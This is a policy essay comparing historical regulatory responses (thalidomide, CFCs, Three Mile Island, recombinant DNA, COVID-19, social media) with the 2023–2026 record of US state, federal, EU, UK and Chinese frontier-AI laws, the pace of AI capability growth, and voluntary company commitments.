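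The 1962 amendments followed a disaster that happened mostly in other countries. Thalidomide, a sedative sold abroad from the late 1950s, caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, distrusted the manufacturer's safety data and kept asking for more. Global Health NOW notes that the agency had limited powers but could refuse a drug on safety grounds. About 20,000 Americans still took thalidomide in an unregulated trial. President Kennedy signed the amendments on 10 October 1962, less than three months after newspapers made Kelsey famous.

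The new law only partly matched the harm. The FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* (2012) explains that the law's best-known requirement was for companies to prove a drug effective, but thalidomide was an effective sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had begun his hearings in 1959 with complaints about drug prices, and his bill was the one available when the scandal broke. The amendments also tightened control of drug trials, and it was weak control of trials that had exposed those 20,000 patients.

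### A treaty before the proof

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Congress acted even though they had no measurements of damage. In *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, Pielke largely credits a congressional staff member, Radford Byerly, with wording in a 1977 law that compelled regulators to act despite scientific uncertainty. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. This was the easy part of cutting CFC use, because pump sprays were a cheap replacement.

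Progress then stopped, and in 1984 the case would have looked like a failure. Industry had blocked a 1980 proposal to limit other uses, the Reagan administration opposed new regulation, and the National Academy of Sciences had cut its estimate of likely ozone loss to between 2 and 4%. DuPont, the largest producer, had stopped its research on replacements.

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) calls it "a political trigger even if it was not a scientific one", because researchers still disagreed about the cause. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Scientists did not attribute the hole to CFCs until March 1988, according to *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023). The treaty required a 50% cut in CFCs by 1998, and amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned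 this into a ban. It also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. Within a decade, production and use of CFCs had fallen by more than 80%.

DuPont's support helped a great deal, and Maxwell and Briscoe think the company had commercial reasons for it. CFCs had become barely profitable. American producers had lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the spray-can ban, while European producers kept selling. Replacements would sell for five to ten times as much, but customers would buy them only if governments limited CFCs everywhere.

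Sources disagree about how close those replacements were in 1987. Dialogue Earth points out that DuPont had identified the leading one in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. Dugoua counted patents that mentioned any of 14 candidate replacements and compared them with patents on similar chemicals unrelated to ozone. By this comparison, patenting rose by about 400% after the treaty, or about 135% under a more cautious method. The rise was gradual, whereas companies that had been hiding finished inventions would probably have patented them all at once. Both accounts can be true, since companies could know which molecule to use and still have a lot of work to do before it worked in every refrigerator.

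The hopeful lesson for AI is that a modest but binding rule can prompt the research that makes a stricter one affordable. However, DuPont had something else to sell, while a developer that the government orders to stop training frontier models has no replacement product.

### An accident without victims

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and the reactor partially melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* says the accident had no detectable health effects, and estimates that the two million people nearby received, on average, about a sixth of the radiation dose of a chest X-ray.

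Even so, J. Samuel Walker, the NRC's historian, calls the accident the most important event in fifty years of American nuclear regulation in *Three Mile Island* (2004). The NRC tightened its rules on equipment, training and emergency planning, and stationed at least two inspectors at every plant. It already licensed every reactor in the country, so it could do much of this without a new statute. Within nine months the industry had also set up an institute to police itself, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*.

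In *TMI Lessons*, Devanney criticizes the response to Three Mile Island. He complains that the official inquiries judged nuclear power unacceptably unsafe because of an accident that did the public no detectable radiation harm. If he is right, the response produced the kind of badly judged rules that Barnett worried about.

Derivan (2014), who wrote *TMI operators did what they were trained to do*, was the shift supervisor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio on 24 September 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open as at Three Mile Island and an almost identical sequence of events began. An engineer at the company that had built both reactors then warned that operators needed clearer instructions. Nobody passed the warning on to the plants, and the Three Mile Island accident happened 13 months after he gave it.

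### Scientists who paused, and a virus that did not

Recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another, is the best example of a technology that people acted on before it had caused any harm. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter that asked scientists everywhere to suspend certain experiments until somebody had assessed the danger. Researchers largely complied. They met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to work out safety rules, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in June 1976.

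Conditions for restraint were unusually good because few laboratories could do the work, hardly anyone was yet making money from it, and the NIH could withdraw a laboratory's grant. But the guidelines did not bind privately funded companies, and Congress debated bills to cover them in 1977 and 1978 but passed none. The NIH soon began relaxing its rules as the feared accidents did not happen. Nobody knows for certain whether the precautions worked or were unnecessary, and James Watson came to regret signing the letter. When an open letter in March 2023 asked AI developers for a six-month pause, the leading companies already had products and competitors, and they carried on.

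COVID-19 tested governments that already had the legal powers, agencies and written plans to respond. China reported a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and closed the city on 23 January. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency a week later. Britain ordered its lockdown on 23 March, twelve weeks after the first report.

This was far faster than the response in the other cases, but still too slow. Infections in Britain were doubling every three or four days in March 2020, so a week's delay meant roughly four times as many. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry called the response "too little, too late" and reported in 2025 that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. Countries with recent experience of similar outbreaks did better. South Korea, which had changed its laws after a 2015 outbreak of MERS,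 another coronavirus, approved a commercial test for the new virus on 4 February.

### Social media

Pessimists about AI most often cite social media, because lawmakers watched it for years and did little. In Britain, 14-year-old Molly Russell killed herself in November 2017 after seeing large amounts of material about self-harm online. A coroner concluded in 2022 that this material had contributed to her death, and the Online Safety Act became law in October 2023. In the United States, the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House of Representatives did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

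Lawmakers had visible victims and ready bills, but other obstacles held them back. Depression has many causes, and researchers still disagree about how much social media adds to it. Many Americans saw rules about content as censorship. No US agency licensed the platforms, and a 1996 law protected them from most lawsuits over what their users posted. By the time the complaints became loud, billions of people were already using the services every day, as Collingridge would have predicted.

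### The lags side by side

| Case | Warning | Harm or alarm | Binding rule | What helped or hindered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug safety | 1933: FDA asks for a new law | Autumn 1937: 107 deaths | June 1938, five years after the warning | Child victims, a pending bill and an existing agency |
| Thalidomide | Late 1961: link to birth defects becomes clear | Births abroad from the late 1950s | October 1962, about a year after the warning | A pending bill, a heroine in the newspapers |
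| CFCs | 1974: theory published | 1985: ozone hole, no identifiable victims | 1978 for US spray cans; 1987 for the treaty | Few producers, and substitutes they could sell |
| US nuclear power | September 1977: near-identical event in Ohio | March 1979: partial meltdown, no detectable health effects | From 1979, about two years after the warning | Public fear, and a regulator that licensed every plant |
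| Recombinant DNA | July 1974: scientists call for a pause | None known | June 1976, for work funded by the NIH | Few laboratories, one main funder, little money at stake |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019: first report | Early 2020 | Three weeks in Wuhan, twelve in Britain | Existing powers; doubt about the virus and fear of the cost |
| Social media and children | No agreed date | From the 2010s; cause disputed | October 2023 in Britain; no US vote by both chambers by the end of 2024 | Diffuse harm, free-speech objections, entrenched users |

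### Two readings of the same record

Optimists point to the column of binding rules. Almost every technology that frightened people, including cars and aircraft, ended up with a regulator, even though each of these industries had lobbyists. If AI follows the pattern, it will get strict rules too, and only the timing is uncertain.

Pessimists point out that the disasters came before the laws. The FDA's own history says the elixir case was "neither the first nor the last time" that a health bill reached a president only after a disaster. Carpenter and Sin say scholars commonly observe that regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals. Learning from disasters works well if the first one is small. A government that takes nine months to act after 107 deaths has been slow, but it can still protect everyone else. If the first disaster is an engineered pandemic, millions of people could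 die in the same nine months, and if it is a permanent loss of control over AI, no government will be left to pass the law.

Although regulation tends to follow deaths, governments have sometimes acted without them. Three Mile Island killed nobody and the ozone hole had no identifiable victims, but both were frightening enough to prompt action. The NIH acted on a letter from the scientists closest to the danger. These cases give some support to the hope that a warning shot could move governments to act before a catastrophe.

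The best argument for optimism is that the 1938 Act, which followed a small disaster, helped prevent a larger one. It gave the FDA a general power to keep unsafe drugs off the market, and Ballentine credits it with saving the United States from a thalidomide disaster 25 years later. The Act could do this because Congress had written it broadly. A ban on antifreeze in medicines would have answered the public's anger in 1938, but it would not have covered a sedative that nobody had yet invented. The AI equivalent of the Act would be a duty to show that a model is safe in every serious respect. The cyber-only trigger in Trump's June order is closer to a ban on antifreeze.

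### What the comparison leaves out

These cases are famous partly because governments eventually acted. A fair test would be to list every serious warning made about a technology in, say, 1925, and count how many led to rules.

Leaded petrol stayed in use for decades despite early deaths, heavy newspaper coverage and an official inquiry. In October 1924, five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey refinery that was making the lead additive. The manufacturer suspended sales, and the Surgeon General called a conference in 1925. His committee found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed in 1926. The federal government did not limit lead in petrol until the 1970s.

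Near-misses are even easier to overlook. Few people outside the industry have heard of what happened at Davis-Besse in 1977. Greenpeace's *An American Chernobyl* (2006) counted nearly 200 near-misses at American reactors in the twenty years after the Chernobyl disaster. Greenpeace campaigns against nuclear power, but it took the cases from the regulator's own documents. According to the report, the regulator had previously identified only one of the eight reactors with the most serious problems as a concern. The worst of the eight cases was again at Davis-Besse, where workers found in 2002 that part of the reactor vessel's lid had degraded. If most near-misses change little, the response to Three Mile Island makes governments look more responsive to warnings than they usually are.

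The historical record also has a deeper selection problem, because it includes only cases that humanity survived. It therefore can't show how often a first disaster is too large to learn from. The perfect survival record that optimists cite would look the same whether the risk had been tiny or people had been lucky.

Seven cases are also too few to show which conditions matter most. Substitutes, few producers, visible victims and an existing agency tend to occur in different combinations, and the lags depend on which events mark their start and end. The ozone case took four years if measured to the spray-can ban and thirteen if measured to the treaty.

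AI also changes faster than most of these technologies, which makes a slow response more dangerous. CFCs were still the same chemicals when governments signed the Montreal Protocol, 13 years after Molina and Rowland published their warning. Developers have replaced their best AI models many times in the four years since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. COVID-19 is the only case in the table where the danger grew faster, and it is also the one where a week's delay made an enormous difference.

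Military value may matter more. Thalidomide and refrigerator gases offered no military advantage, so nuclear weapons are a closer comparison to AI. The United States used them in 1945, but the first treaty to limit their testing came in 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, and both superpowers went on building them. An alarming event can even speed up a race. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, Congress sharply increased funding for science education in less than a year. If Americans learned that a Chinese AI model had broken into their power grid, they might well demand faster AI development.

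Harm from AI could also be harder to see. Doctors in Oklahoma connected the elixir to their patients' deaths within about five weeks of the first shipment, because the patients had all taken the same red liquid. Leicht warned that damage from an AI-assisted attack may look like damage from any other attack. AI's gradual effects may resemble those of social media.

AI is easier to regulate than these technologies in one respect, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models and a regulator would know who they are. But the FDA could refuse a drug, the NRC could withdraw a licence and the NIH could cut off a grant, and all three had those powers before the public alarms they are best known for. CAISI depends on developers' agreement and cannot refuse a release. The EU's AI Office has powers closer to those of the three agencies, but only over models on the European market.

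## Which AI laws were passed, weakened, delayed or repealed

By early December 2026 the United States had no binding federal statute on the safety of frontier models, and Congress had given no agency authority over frontier AI like the FDA's over drugs. The laws that bind frontier developers come from the European Union, a few American states and China. Legislators weakened most of these laws before passing them, although the EU's rules on frontier models grew stronger.

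### The federal order that Trump revoked

For a short time, the federal government placed binding requirements on frontier developers. Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required companies training the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of their safety tests. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, notes that these requirements rested on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents powers to ensure the nation's defence. Because the law already existed, Biden could act without Congress and within a year of ChatGPT's release.

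Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office and less than fifteen months after it was issued (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). Three days later he signed another order directing officials to identify everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy (Holland & Knight, 2025). The Commerce Department never finished a rule it had proposed in September 2024 that would have required the companies to report regularly.

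Biden's early, binding order didn't last, but the testing institute his administration set up at the same time survived. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025. This somewhat supports Leicht's advice to build expert bodies first, because a new president had more use for the staff than for the rules.

### Washington against the states

Until Mythos, the Trump administration dealt with AI safety mainly by trying to pre-empt state laws, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). Its allies in Congress put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into the 2025 budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The administration's allies tried again with the annual defence bill that winter and failed. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman who doesn't oppose pre-emption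 in principle, complained that state law "can't simply be replaced with nothing" (Broadband Breakfast, *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks*, 2025).

A senator could have voted against the ban without having any opinion about frontier models, because it would also have covered state laws on child safety and faked images. But its 99 to 1 defeat does count against a simple version of Olson's argument, because much of the technology industry wanted the ban.

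Trump then acted without Congress, signing an order on 11 December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he also threatened to withhold federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republicans as well as Democrats objected. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, argued that "an executive order can't block states".

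In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. EPIC disputes that the president or the commission has the authority to displace state law.

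White House pressure may still have helped defeat a bill in Utah. Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days. His bill cleared a House committee without a dissenting vote. On 12 February the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate, but Fiefia plans to bring it back.

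Colorado is a less clear case. Its 2024 AI Act addressed discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring, so it had little to do with catastrophic risk. The state postponed the law in 2025 after businesses complained. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department then sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a weaker replacement based on giving people notice. The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Colorado's own politicians had been uneasy about the law from the start.

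Supporters of pre-emption have a reasonable case. Matt Schruers, who runs a technology trade group, argued at a debate on 1 December that companies need one standard for all fifty states and that conflicting rules cost small firms the most. He gave the example of laws that require a website to verify users' ages but limit the personal data it may keep to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His group also estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but that figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI.

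The case for overriding state laws is weaker for frontier safety than for websites, because the states' frontier laws require much the same things and the companies they cover are very large. The more serious question is what Congress would replace them with.

### What California and New York cut

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have been the strictest frontier AI law in the country. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to be able to shut these models down completely, and could not have released any that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. An outside auditor would have checked their compliance every year.

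Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. They removed a proposed state agency to oversee developers, replaced criminal penalties for false statements with civil ones, and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the most expensive models, even though a smaller model used in a high-risk setting might be more dangerous.

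Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener used their report to write a milder bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state, and not punish employees who raise concerns. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million. SB 53 leaves out the vetoed bill's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down and its ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous one. Legislators also removed a requirement for outside audits from 2030 that was in an earlier draft of SB 53.

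New York also weakened its RAISE Act after the legislature had passed it. The version passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators amend it. The amended law drops the prohibition, requires developers to publish safety frameworks as California does, and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. But it gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents, whereas California normally allows 15 days.

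Both states dropped the clause that could have kept a dangerous model off the market. The remaining provisions make a developer follow its own published framework. If the framework says that the company will test whether its model can help with biological weapons, the state can fine the company for skipping the test. But neither law gives the state much power to demand a higher standard if the framework sets a low one.

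SB 53 might not have existed without SB 1047, though a pessimist can fairly say that industry won the argument over substance. Illinois then went further in 2026 with SB 315, which requires annual third-party audits, a requirement California had twice considered and dropped. If more states add a duty each time, a weak first law could lead to a strict one. That would fit Barnett's prediction that rules will tighten as models improve, but three states are not enough to establish a trend.

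### The FRONTIER Act

The closest thing to a federal frontier safety law is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a House bill. It began on 4 June 2026 as part of a 269-page draft from Jay Obernolte (Republican, California) and Lori Trahan (Democrat, Massachusetts). Analysts cited in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) say the draft borrowed from the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The draft would have made companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue publish safety plans and pay licensed auditors to check them every six months. *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that it would also have given CAISI a legal basis and $300 million over three years.

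In exchange, the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. This turned many natural supporters against it. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought that pre-empting state laws made it do more harm than good. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that it turned a floor for state AI laws into "a federal ceiling". On 16 June, 104 Democratic state legislators, 98 Republicans and one independent asked Congress to remove the pre-emption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

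The sponsors split the draft into several bills and introduced the frontier safety part on 23 July, with narrower pre-emption. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office describes its rules for frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Every developer of such a model would have to publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks when deploying it. Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and have revenues above $50 million would also have to write and follow a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. Those that have spent at least $10 billion and have revenues above $5 billion would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess their safety continuously.

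California had already considered a version of this last idea. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers and that certified developers get some protection from lawsuits. A separate bill, AB 1405, proposed a public register of AI auditors with rules on their independence. The federal bill addresses the same concern about independence by requiring Congress's audit office to report every year on whether the verifiers are too close to the industry.

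The bill's most powerful section deals with emergencies. If a verifier working with a very large developer finds, for example, that a model could soon help someone release a virus that kills more than 50 people, the verifier must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model through a provisional order, which expires after 45 days. A final order requires a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", lasts 90 days, and needs a new finding each time the Secretary renews it. The company can demand a hearing at which the government must justify the order, and can then go to court. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and deliberately breaking one would be a crime.

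If it worked as written, this would fill a gap in existing law, because an order could cover a model that is never sold. It also limits the government, because no other federal official could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

There are weaknesses too. Verifiers would judge a developer's precautions adequate if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A company that expects its model to cure several diseases could use that standard to defend a considerable chance of disaster. The official in charge could also raise the coverage thresholds by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation, Congress might have to amend the law to cover those models.

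The summary of the July bill lists no expiry date for the pre-emption. In September, however, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) still reported a three-year limit, as in the June draft. Fiefia criticized that limit in December, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a new version of the bill, which would leave in place state laws stricter than the federal one. It would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build better AI with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. They make the bill stronger and remove safety groups' main objection, but they may also lose it the Republican votes it needs.

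### Could a federal bill become law?

Congress had done little with the bill by the time Trahan rewrote it. In September, Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a vote on a combined package in December. Eleven other bills from the original draft had cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). "It is a frustratingly slow process," Obernolte said. That same month, the Senate blocked a Republican senator's bill requiring developers to install a way for people to shut their systems down (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*).

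Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Even if they all voted for an AI bill, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives if every member voted.

Trump has given plenty of reason to expect a veto. In September he called the concerns about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Since the election he has promised to veto Democratic bills, though he describes his veto as a way to start negotiations. His examples of possible deals are health care and immigration (Cyprus Mail, *Trump says Democrats facing veto power should work with him*, 2026). One analyst quoted by AP suggested that Democrats match their AI proposals to the White House's March framework. That framework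 asks Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI, so a bill that followed it closely could leave out catastrophic risk.

Another route is to attach AI rules to a bill that members of both parties feel they have to pass, such as the annual defence bill. Congress has overridden only one of Trump's 12 vetoes, and that was on the defence bill, according to Outlook India's *Trump's 'Mr Veto' Strategy*. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that AI rules without broad support would have to be attached to such a bill. Supporters of pre-emption tried this in 2025 and failed. The National Law Review article also says comprehensive legislation may stay out of reach unless there is a major AI incident.

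### Europe's law, and what the Omnibus changed

The EU's AI Act became tougher on frontier AI as it went through the legislature. The European Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 sorted AI systems by their use. It banned a few uses, put strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as recruitment, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT was released while the European Parliament and national governments were still working on the text, and in June 2023 Parliament added duties for the models underlying such products.

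France, Germany and Italy tried to replace those duties with codes of conduct that November, partly out of concern for European start-ups. They mostly failed, and in December 2023 negotiators agreed on binding duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most capable. The law took effect in August 2024, the duties on new models in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine their developers in August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

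In 2026 the EU amended the Act with a law called the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the law is only partly the postponement many people describe. The duties on high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure were due to begin on 2 August 2026 but now begin on 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, the date is now 2 August 2028. The EU said it delayed the duties because technical standards were late and national authorities were unprepared.

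The Omnibus left the duties on general-purpose models in force, and the power to fine their developers began on schedule six days later. It also gave the AI Office inspection powers and sole responsibility for most AI systems whose developer also makes the underlying model, such as ChatGPT. Its new bans on AI-generated child abuse material and on sexual images of real people without their consent began to apply on 2 December 2026.

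So the delay mostly concerns risks other than those from frontier AI. It matters somewhat for frontier AI, since a power company that lets a frontier model run part of its grid will face the high-risk rules 16 months later than planned. The EU also postponed these duties much faster than it created them. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025 and it became law eight months later, while the original Act took more than three years. Developers who dislike the general-purpose rules now know that the EU may postpone its deadlines.

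### Britain's missing bill and China's quick rules

Britain recognised the risks of frontier AI early but has not legislated on them. In 2018 a House of Lords committee thought the real dangers of AI were "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines, and governments of the time preferred to leave AI to existing regulators. By the end of 2023 Britain had hosted the first international summit on AI safety and set up UK AISI. The Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. A year later the new government had still not produced them (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025, *From Turing to Tomorrow*). In September 2026 the government's official AI policy update again listed no frontier AI bill.

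Britain had some of the best government expertise on frontier models in the world, so ignorance doesn't explain this well. Ritchie and colleagues describe a government torn between reducing risk and using AI for economic growth. They also note that Britain lacks America's direct influence over the industry and the EU's power to shape markets. A British minister could reasonably wonder how much a British law would change at OpenAI or Google, and whether it would drive investment elsewhere.

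China regulates AI much faster than the EU, which took years to agree on its AI Act. China's main internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, issued the final version in July and put it into force on 15 August, four months after the draft.

China moved quickly but still weakened its rules between the draft and the final version. The draft would have required companies to guarantee the accuracy of their training data, while the final version requires only that they take effective measures to improve it. The final rules also exempt research and development that doesn't offer a service to the Chinese public, so they barely cover a company that builds a dangerous model and uses it internally. China has since added rules on labelling AI-generated content and on chatbots that imitate human companions. All these rules are binding and the state can clearly enforce them,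 but most address dangers other than the risks of frontier AI.

### The record in dates

The table leaves out general laws that courts might apply to AI.

| Measure | Timeline | Strongest power or duty | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: Biden's executive order | Signed October 2023; reporting duties began within months | Compulsory reports on large training runs and safety tests | Revoked January 2025 |
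| US: FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026; not passed | Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model | New version outlined November 2026 |
| California: SB 1047 | Introduced February 2024; vetoed September 2024 | Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Milder SB 53 followed |
| California: SB 53 | Introduced January 2025; signed September 2025; enforceable January 2026 | Fines for breaking a published safety framework | None so far; Congress could pre-empt parts |
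| New York: RAISE Act | Introduced March 2025; signed December 2025; enforceable January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours, with fines | Weakened by agreement with the governor |
| Illinois: SB 315 | Passed 2026 | Annual third-party audits | None so far; Congress could pre-empt parts |
| Colorado: AI Act | Introduced April 2024; signed May 2024; never took effect | Duty of care against discrimination by AI | Postponed 2025; replaced by a weaker law May 2026 |
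| EU: AI Act, general-purpose models | Proposed April 2021; signed June 2024; fines from August 2026 | Commission can fine developers and restrict or recall models | AI Office strengthened July 2026 |
| EU: AI Act, high-risk uses | Proposed April 2021; signed June 2024; most duties from December 2027 | Safety duties before a system goes on the market | Delayed by up to 16 months |
| UK: frontier AI bill | Promised 2024; no bill published | None | None |
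| China: generative AI measures | Draft April 2023; issued July 2023; enforceable August 2023 | Security assessment and registration before some public services open | Research exempted before the final version |

No legislature in the table has repealed a law on frontier models after it took effect. The only binding frontier rule that a government has revoked outright is Biden's, which was an executive order rather than a statute. This is mild evidence that statutes last, but the oldest of these laws has been enforceable for little more than three years, and California's for less than one year.

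### Sixty-three months

A little over 63 months separate the Commission's proposal on 21 April 2021 from the start of its fining powers on 2 August 2026. A common measure of AI progress is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that models can complete. METR, an American research group that tests AI models, found that GPT-4, released in March 2023, succeeded half the time at tasks of about three and a half minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the figure was about 12 hours, roughly 200 times as long.

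In estimates published in mid-2026, UK AISI and Anthropic put the doubling time for task length at about four months. At that rate, task length would double almost 16 times in 63 months, growing about 55,000-fold. That figure is certainly too high for this period, because progress was slower before 2024. METR's average for 2019 to 2025 was a doubling about every seven months, which would give nine doublings over the same 63 months, or about 500-fold growth.

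The choice of starting date also matters. Negotiators agreed on the general-purpose rules in December 2023, about 32 months before anyone could be fined for breaking them. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, it would grow 256-fold in that time, or eight doublings. California took about 12 months to get SB 53 from introduction to enforcement, which is three doublings, or an eightfold increase. China's four months equal one doubling.

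Even on the most favourable of the Western figures, a legislator who began writing a rule in January 2025 for models that could work alone for an hour would, at the current rate of AI progress, have seen it take effect when models could work alone for a whole day.

However, the comparison is a weaker guide to danger than it seems. METR's tasks come mostly from software and research, and a model that can work for twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous. METR also considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so nobody knows exactly how far the trend has continued. Nor does a law become obsolete every time a model improves. A duty to test whether a model can help with biological weapons applies equally whether the model works for an hour or a week. The AI Act also lets the Commission adjust the threshold for its strictest duties without going back to Parliament.

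Specific details in a law, such as a named benchmark or a fixed amount of computation, become outdated, which is another reason to write AI laws as broadly as the 1938 drug law. But good drafting can't help in the first years of a danger, when no law is in force yet.

### What a count of laws misses

American states considered 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to Schruers's trade group. Most of those laws deal with faked images, chatbots, government use of AI and similar subjects, and don't affect how anyone trains a frontier model. Congress's best-known recent law on AI, the Take It Down Act of 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It is a sensible response to a real harm, but it doesn't address risks such as an engineered virus.

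Counting laws also gives a weak law the same weight as a strong one. SB 53 adds one to the total and SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, adds nothing, but a Californian who worried about catastrophe would probably have preferred SB 1047 to several laws like SB 53. Still, some diluted laws are worth having. The cuts were part of what it took to get them signed, and a reporting duty can give the next legislature the evidence it needs to go further.

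Laws can also change what companies do without leading to an enforcement case. If a developer's lawyers persuade it to spend another month on safety tests because of a possible fine, the public sees only a later release. Even the prospect of a law can have the same effect. A lack of fines might mean that companies obey the rules, that nobody is checking, or that the rules require so little that everyone complies.

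Federal opposition can also deter legislators from writing bills. The White House's letter to Utah and the bill it helped to stop are public, but no statistics would count a state senator elsewhere who read about what happened and decided not to write a bill.

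## Whether companies kept the promises they made to governments

While legislatures debated these laws, governments also asked AI companies for promises. These take only weeks to negotiate and don't require a legislative vote or risk a governor's veto. If the companies had kept their promises, the slowness of legislation would matter much less.

### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to red-team their models, which means attacking them to find dangerous behaviour, and to let outsiders do the same. They also promised to share information about risks with governments and one another, guard their model weights against theft, and reward people who reported flaws. The remaining commitments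 were to watermark AI-generated images and audio, report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do, study harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

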